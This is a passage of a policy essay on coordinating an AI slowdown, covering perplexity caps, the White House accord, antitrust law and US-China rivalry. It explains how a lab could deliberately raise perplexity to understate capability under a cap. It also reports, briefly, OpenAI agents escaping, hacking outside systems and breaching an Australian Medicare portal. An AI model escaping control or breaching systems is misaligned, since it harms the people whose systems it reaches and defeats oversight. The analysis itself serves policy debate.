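On November 30, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed two principles. One is "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", as Downes quotes them. The other is that labs should show their safeguards are good enough before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants the first threshold based on how well people can still follow what AI models are doing.

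The proposal resembles Amodei's fifth principle but leaves out more. Constantin points out that OpenAI didn't propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or suggest a penalty. OpenAI says shared rules would keep cautious labs from being left behind. That is the right problem to solve, but without a penalty, a lab that ignores the rules still gets ahead.

OpenAI did offer a way to measure progress. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. If it gives the tokens that actually appear probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

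(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

For example, suppose the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This is the same uncertainty, on average, as choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

OpenAI has used its own version of this measure since at least 2019 and calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". In late November, OpenAI published its scores over time. Pachocki argues that perplexity is a better measure than ordinary benchmarks, which he says labs can game and interpret in different ways.

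Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but had doubts. According to Newsroom America, he said that perplexity doesn't track the full range of a model's abilities, that labs can game it too, and that a limit could push them toward post-training, the work a lab does on a model after pretraining. The last worry seems well founded, because reasoning models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining and isn't meant to improve text prediction. A lab at the perplexity limit could keep making its model much better at research without breaking the rule. Anthropic prefers to compare several measures at once. That would be harder to evade, but labs would have more to argue about when the measures gave conflicting results.

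A cap on capability would also give labs a reason to make their models look worse than they are. Labs normally game benchmarks to make their models look better, which is fairly hard to do with perplexity on unseen text. But perplexity is easy to raise deliberately. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 every time, so its perplexity is 2. If the lab lowers that probability to 2/5 and spreads the rest thinly over many other tokens, the perplexity rises to 2.5. The model still ranks the same token first and is just as capable.

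Outside testing could prevent most of this. An evaluator with the model's weights could undo the hedging. The evaluator would also need to keep the test passages secret and score every lab's model per character rather than per token, because labs divide text into tokens differently. Rival labs can't base an agreement on perplexity scores they calculate and report themselves, but with these safeguards perplexity could be one useful check on pretraining.

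### What the labs have actually signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the only document that all the leading American labs have signed. President Trump announced it on September 29, 2026, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia as signatories. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a single page that asks for "four layers of controls and auditing". Outside evaluators would do some of the checking, and boards would oversee safety independently. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) stresses that the accord is voluntary.

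Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast labs develop AI, so Gan doubts it will slow the race.

The accord could slightly improve trust, one of the conditions for cooperation that Askell and her coauthors describe. If outside evaluators confirm that each lab follows its own safety rules, labs have less reason to suspect each other of breaking them. But the accord doesn't limit how quickly labs can train their next models, so a careful lab still loses as much as before if others rush, and a rushing lab still gains as much.

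The accord still has some value. It commits Meta and xAI, which had weaker records on disclosure, to the same kinds of checks as Anthropic. It also mentions possible future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for stronger measures. Amodei told reporters it was "a start", but David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as if the matter were settled.

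News on the day of the signing cast doubt on self-policing. According to Basu's summary, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, OpenAI already had the information an auditor would have looked for, but needed someone with the authority to make it respond.

### Why competition law gets in the way

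The labs could in theory go further by themselves. Amodei and Altman could each promise not to train a model above some size before next summer, and METR could check that they complied. But Amodei writes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement between labs to delay better models would leave customers with a worse product for longer, and it could fall into either group. Companies that break the law can face criminal charges, and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses.

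A good motive is a weak defense in antitrust law. Labs that agreed to slow down for safety would be making almost the same argument that the Supreme Court rejected in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous. It held that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and that anyone who wanted an exception should ask Congress for one.

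Regulators have also acted against agreements about the pace of technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. An agreement among labs to hold back technology they think endangers the public would be morally very different from one to hold back pollution controls, but its form would be similar, and few general counsels would want to test it in court.

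Safety talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind carry less legal risk if they keep to test methods, security and incidents. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for signs of misalignment and published the results. The legal risk rises sharply if the labs discuss when each will train its next model or how much compute it will use, but an agreement to slow down would have to cover both.

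A lab may also announce a delay on its own and hope its rivals will follow. That isn't an agreement, although a court could treat a pattern of public signals as evidence of one. Competitors can also lobby together for a law that restrains all of them, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to government since 1961. This may be partly why Amodei and Altman have published their proposals in essays addressed to lawmakers and the industry.

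The executive branch could help somewhat. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but state governments and private plaintiffs could still sue. In 2020 the government used the Defense Production Act to let makers of medical supplies coordinate under government supervision during the pandemic. This shows that supervised exceptions can work, at least in an emergency.

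Only Congress can give the labs lasting protection from antitrust law. A 2026 bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would exempt some cooperation on AI safety. For a slowdown, it matters most whether an exemption covers agreements to limit speed. In Gan's model, extra safety research lowers the risk far less on its own than when combined with a common rule on speed, so an exemption only for sharing safety research would miss most of that benefit.

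A good reason to keep an exemption narrow is that labs allowed to meet about training schedules could also discuss prices or wages. Customers would also find it hard to tell whether a lab had delayed a model for safety or to protect profits from an older one. Congress could require that government officials attend the meetings, that the terms be published, and that the exemption expire unless lawmakers renew it. But an exemption only permits cooperation, so Meta could still decline to join, which would put the labs that did join at a disadvantage.

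### Who would write the rules

Many objections to pacing are about who would gain from it. Regulatory capture means that an industry comes to control the rules that restrain it. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is normal, and that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic on X of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

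Some of Amodei's principles could work that way. Suppose the required tests and audits cost $50 million a year. Anthropic takes in that much in less than seven hours at its third-quarter pace, while a new lab with $1 billion of annual revenue would have to spend 5 percent of that on them.

Amodei's outline, however, would exempt any company that isn't near the frontier. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, Amodei also says federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that a lab that complies with it should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A lab writing rules to protect itself would want a weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits, so his proposals are fairly strong evidence against the crudest version of the charge. Congress could still drop those terms and keep the parts that suit the largest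 labs.

Rules that exempt startups can still protect the leaders from their nearest rivals, so Karpf's observation that Anthropic was winning when it proposed a slowdown is relevant here. Whether the rules protect the leader depends largely on how they are drafted. Suppose one lab is five weeks ahead of another and the law requires a 60-day wait before a lab can use a new model. If the law covers any model that beats the lab's own previous one, both labs wait and the leader stays five weeks ahead. If it covers only models that beat every existing model, the follower can use an equally good model as soon as it has one, more than three weeks before the leader can.

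A cap on compute raises the same difficulty. If one lab has 10 units of compute and its rival has 4, a rule that limits research to 10 percent of each lab's compute leaves them 1 unit and 0.4 units for research, so the larger lab keeps its advantage. A flat limit of 0.4 units would make them equal. Both rules slow the race, but the labs would fight hard over which to adopt. An independent agency should make that choice, because each lab will find good safety reasons for the rule that favors it.

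Zuckerberg objects that labs don't need an agreement, since each can already take as long as safety requires. That may hold for faults that drive customers away, but it doesn't address Pachocki's point that a lab acting alone may lose its influence to a less careful one. Sacks prefers to rely on existing liability law. Amodei agrees that liability should stay but thinks it can't ensure safety without regulation.

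Parekh reports that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Amodei's September proposal within hours, while Jensen Huang dissented. Huang has also opposed Amodei all year over open-source AI and sales to China. Nvidia's signature on the White House accord fits his position, since the accord calls for audits and leaves Nvidia's customers free to buy as many chips as they want. Musk's support is hard to weigh because he backed the 2023 call for a pause in the same month that he registered xAI.

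If incumbents did manage to shut out rivals, the effect on safety would be mixed. Most of the formal models predict less danger with fewer labs. But the remaining labs would have more power and fewer competitors to check it, and OpenAI itself says in its November statement that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. That trade might be acceptable, but only to someone who fears an accident more than a company that nobody can overrule.

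For now, the politics are unfavorable to any binding limit. Parekh writes that Washington "called it a hoax" soon after the September essay, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of a bill. It would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

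## Does competition with China change the answer?

Competition with China gives American labs a good reason not to stop for years while Chinese labs carry on. It doesn't rule out a joint slowdown of several months, because the best Chinese models are about that far behind. It also explains little of the rivalry among the top American labs, which are only weeks apart.

People who oppose a slowdown usually argue that Chinese labs would overtake American ones, and that the Chinese government would then gain whatever power AGI brings. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's zero-sum version of this argument, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Amodei wants to slow down, but he rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

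The argument has four premises:

1. China is racing for the same goal.
2. Chinese labs are close enough to pass American labs that slow down.
3. Arriving first is decisive.
4. Nobody could verify an agreement to slow down together.

If any of these is badly wrong, American labs have more room to slow down than the argument suggests.

### Whether China is racing

Chinese companies have stated the goal of building AGI more plainly than the Chinese government has. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company is aiming for AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published a month earlier, is mostly about using AI in industry, science and public services.

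Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They don't find the level of secrecy and control over technology that accompanied the nuclear arms race. Chinese labs give away the weights of their best models, which would be odd if China saw them as weapons. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, who concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

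Some of those actors profit from the story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used that story to lobby for military partnerships, lighter regulation and export controls. But a company can have a selfish reason to say something true, and public behavior wouldn't reveal a secret government program. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may start to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing.

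The first premise matters less than it seems, because Chinese labs can overtake a lab that has stopped just by continuing their work, even if they aren't racing.

### How much of the lead the labs could spend

The measured gap between American and Chinese models averaged about seven months. Suppose at today's speed American labs are 12 months away from some dangerous level of capability, and Chinese labs are 19 months away. If the American labs took six months longer, they would still get there first, by one month. If they took a year longer, they would get there five months after the Chinese labs.

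So the second premise is false for short slowdowns and true for long ones, if Chinese labs keep up their pace. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is longer than the lead.

But the speed of Chinese labs depends partly on American ones. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American labs would slow Chinese labs too, partly because the American models they distill would be less capable. In the example, Chinese labs would need to lose a little more than a fifth of their speed to arrive after American labs if the American slowdown lasted one year, and nearly half if it lasted two. Less distillation would probably cause only part of that loss.

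The American labs also share the lead over China. If Anthropic alone stopped for three months, it would probably fall behind OpenAI or Google long before a Chinese lab caught up with the United States. Executives who cite China as the reason for not slowing down alone therefore face more immediate competition from other American labs. A joint American slowdown would ease that competition and still leave the labs ahead of China for the first several months.

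### Using chip controls to buy time

Amodei wants to widen the United States' lead over China so that labs can give up some of it for safety work. In his September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He also called for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese labs' use of data centers in other countries. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would then give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

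The plan relies on compute because the American advantage is largest there. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and writes that democracies have a substantial lead in it, which export controls help protect.

The US government has been inconsistent about chip controls. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened them, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But in November 2026 it closed a gap that Amodei had complained about, through which Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips in foreign data centers without importing them. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

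The effect could be large, since Moonshot reportedly expects to release major models at most half as often if it loses this access entirely. If all Chinese labs slowed to half speed, they would take 38 months to reach the dangerous level in the example, and American labs could take two extra years and still reach it first.

That is an optimistic reading of one lab's forecast. Licenses may let some of the computing power through, other Chinese labs may have more chips at home, and a lab that releases half as often may improve its models more each time. A company hurt by a rule also has reason to describe the damage as severe. But the forecast does suggest that chips still limit at least one leading Chinese lab, even though it can learn from American models.

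A bigger lead over China would not by itself make the labs use it for safety. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued, much like Amodei, that the United States should compete fiercely so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed the government would make safety a priority, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. In Armstrong's model, a leader with a large lead takes full precautions, but that leader has no close rivals at home. Several evenly matched American labs could use the extra time from chip controls to keep racing each other. Chip controls therefore give the labs time to slow down, but something else, such as a law, would have to make them do it.

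The controls may also make it harder to reach an agreement with China. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan reports that the technology commentator Xiang Ligang accused Amodei of admitting that pacing would need China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, so the controls would also help its business. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues more broadly that competition between the two countries has slowed work on an international safety framework.

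Some evidence suggests that the two policies can coexist, at least on a small scale. Less than two weeks after the ministry's attack on Amodei, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI on November 19, the day the new chip rule took effect, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A limit on how fast both countries develop AI would require much more of China, and China would find it harder to accept if it preserved an American lead.

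### If arriving first were decisive

The third premise is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that this premise is a reason not to race. A government that saw a rival getting close to such an advantage would fear for its survival and might attack first. They also argue that racing would raise the chance of losing control of the AI, and that even a successful race could undermine democracy in the winning country, because whoever controlled the system would have power that nobody else could check.

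In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also co-wrote the triple-risk paper, doubt the premise that winning would allow complete domination. Spies might soon steal the leader's advances, for instance. They therefore think supporters of racing overstate the benefits as well as understate the danger. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even from a superintelligent opponent. A country that kept a working nuclear deterrent would be hard to dominate.

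Together, these two replies make racing harder to defend. If arriving first is decisive, a race is very likely to frighten the other side. If it isn't, there is less to gain by taking risks to arrive first. The argument that fear would lead to an attack is the weaker of the two, because Rendall and colleagues themselves expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have seen it, which would make a preventive war less likely. They think a race could still make a war over Taiwan more likely, because Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

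*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter a race by threatening sabotage. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project with cyberattacks or, if those failed, by striking its data centers. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If both governments believed the threat, a lab that rushed ahead would risk an attack on its data centers. The main objection is that the threat may not be believable. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. They also think it is unclear whether cyberattacks alone could stop a project.

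That leaves the risk of losing control, which doesn't depend on anyone starting a war. How much of this risk American labs should accept to stay ahead depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be. Suppose that if the American labs race, they arrive first 80 percent of the time and AI stays under human control 70 percent of the time, whoever wins. If they slow down alone, they arrive first only 40 percent of the time, but the chance of keeping control rises to 85 percent. Count an American victory with AI under control as worth 1, a loss of control as 0 and a Chinese victory with AI under control as *v*. Racing is then worth

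0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*),

and slowing down alone is worth

0.85 × (0.4 + 0.6*v*).

Slowing down alone is better if *v* is above about 0.6. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why people who agree about the technical danger can disagree about China. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would mean permanent worldwide dictatorship will put *v* near zero and want to race. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated". He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

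If both countries slowed down equally, the American labs would still reach AGI first 80 percent of the time, with an 85 percent chance of keeping control. In this example, slowing down together is better for the United States than racing, however bad a Chinese victory would be. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise.

### Whether anyone could check an agreement

Past arms treaties support both sides of the debate over verification. The 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles worked for many years and let each country's inspectors visit the other's bases. The 1972 convention on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret program despite it. Inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can find a laboratory.

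Today's frontier training is closer to the missiles in this respect, because it needs very large numbers of chips in data centers that use a great deal of power. Better algorithms will make it more like the laboratory, and Rendall and colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They are also not sure that either government would accept the monitoring an agreement would need. Placing an American evaluator such as METR in a Chinese lab, or a Chinese one in an American lab, would also be much harder than placing METR in Anthropic.

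A strict long-term limit may be impossible to verify, but a temporary limit on the largest training runs is more realistic. If Katzke and Futerman are right that the race is a trust dilemma, imperfect checks could be enough. But if a government would cheat even when it was sure the other side was complying, inspectors would have to catch nearly every violation.

Some cooperation doesn't require inspectors. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too. Rendall and colleagues apply the same reasoning to alignment, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. American labs can publish safety methods that Chinese labs could use without waiting for a treaty, but they would have to hold back methods that also make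 models more capable.

### The incident hotline

The two governments have so far agreed to talk about AI but not to slow its development. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay.

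Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that the United States and China would be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the November summit in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterward that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). None of this limits how fast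 a lab can train its next model, so it doesn't change what a lab gains by hurrying.

The hotline is meant for a different danger. If agents like the ones that escaped from OpenAI broke into a Chinese power company, China might mistake this for an attack by the American government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But the governments haven't said who will staff the channel, which incidents they will report or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

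The hotline will also depend on labs reporting incidents promptly, because a government can't warn another about an incident it hasn't heard of, and a warning that reached Beijing months late would do little to prevent a misunderstanding. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).
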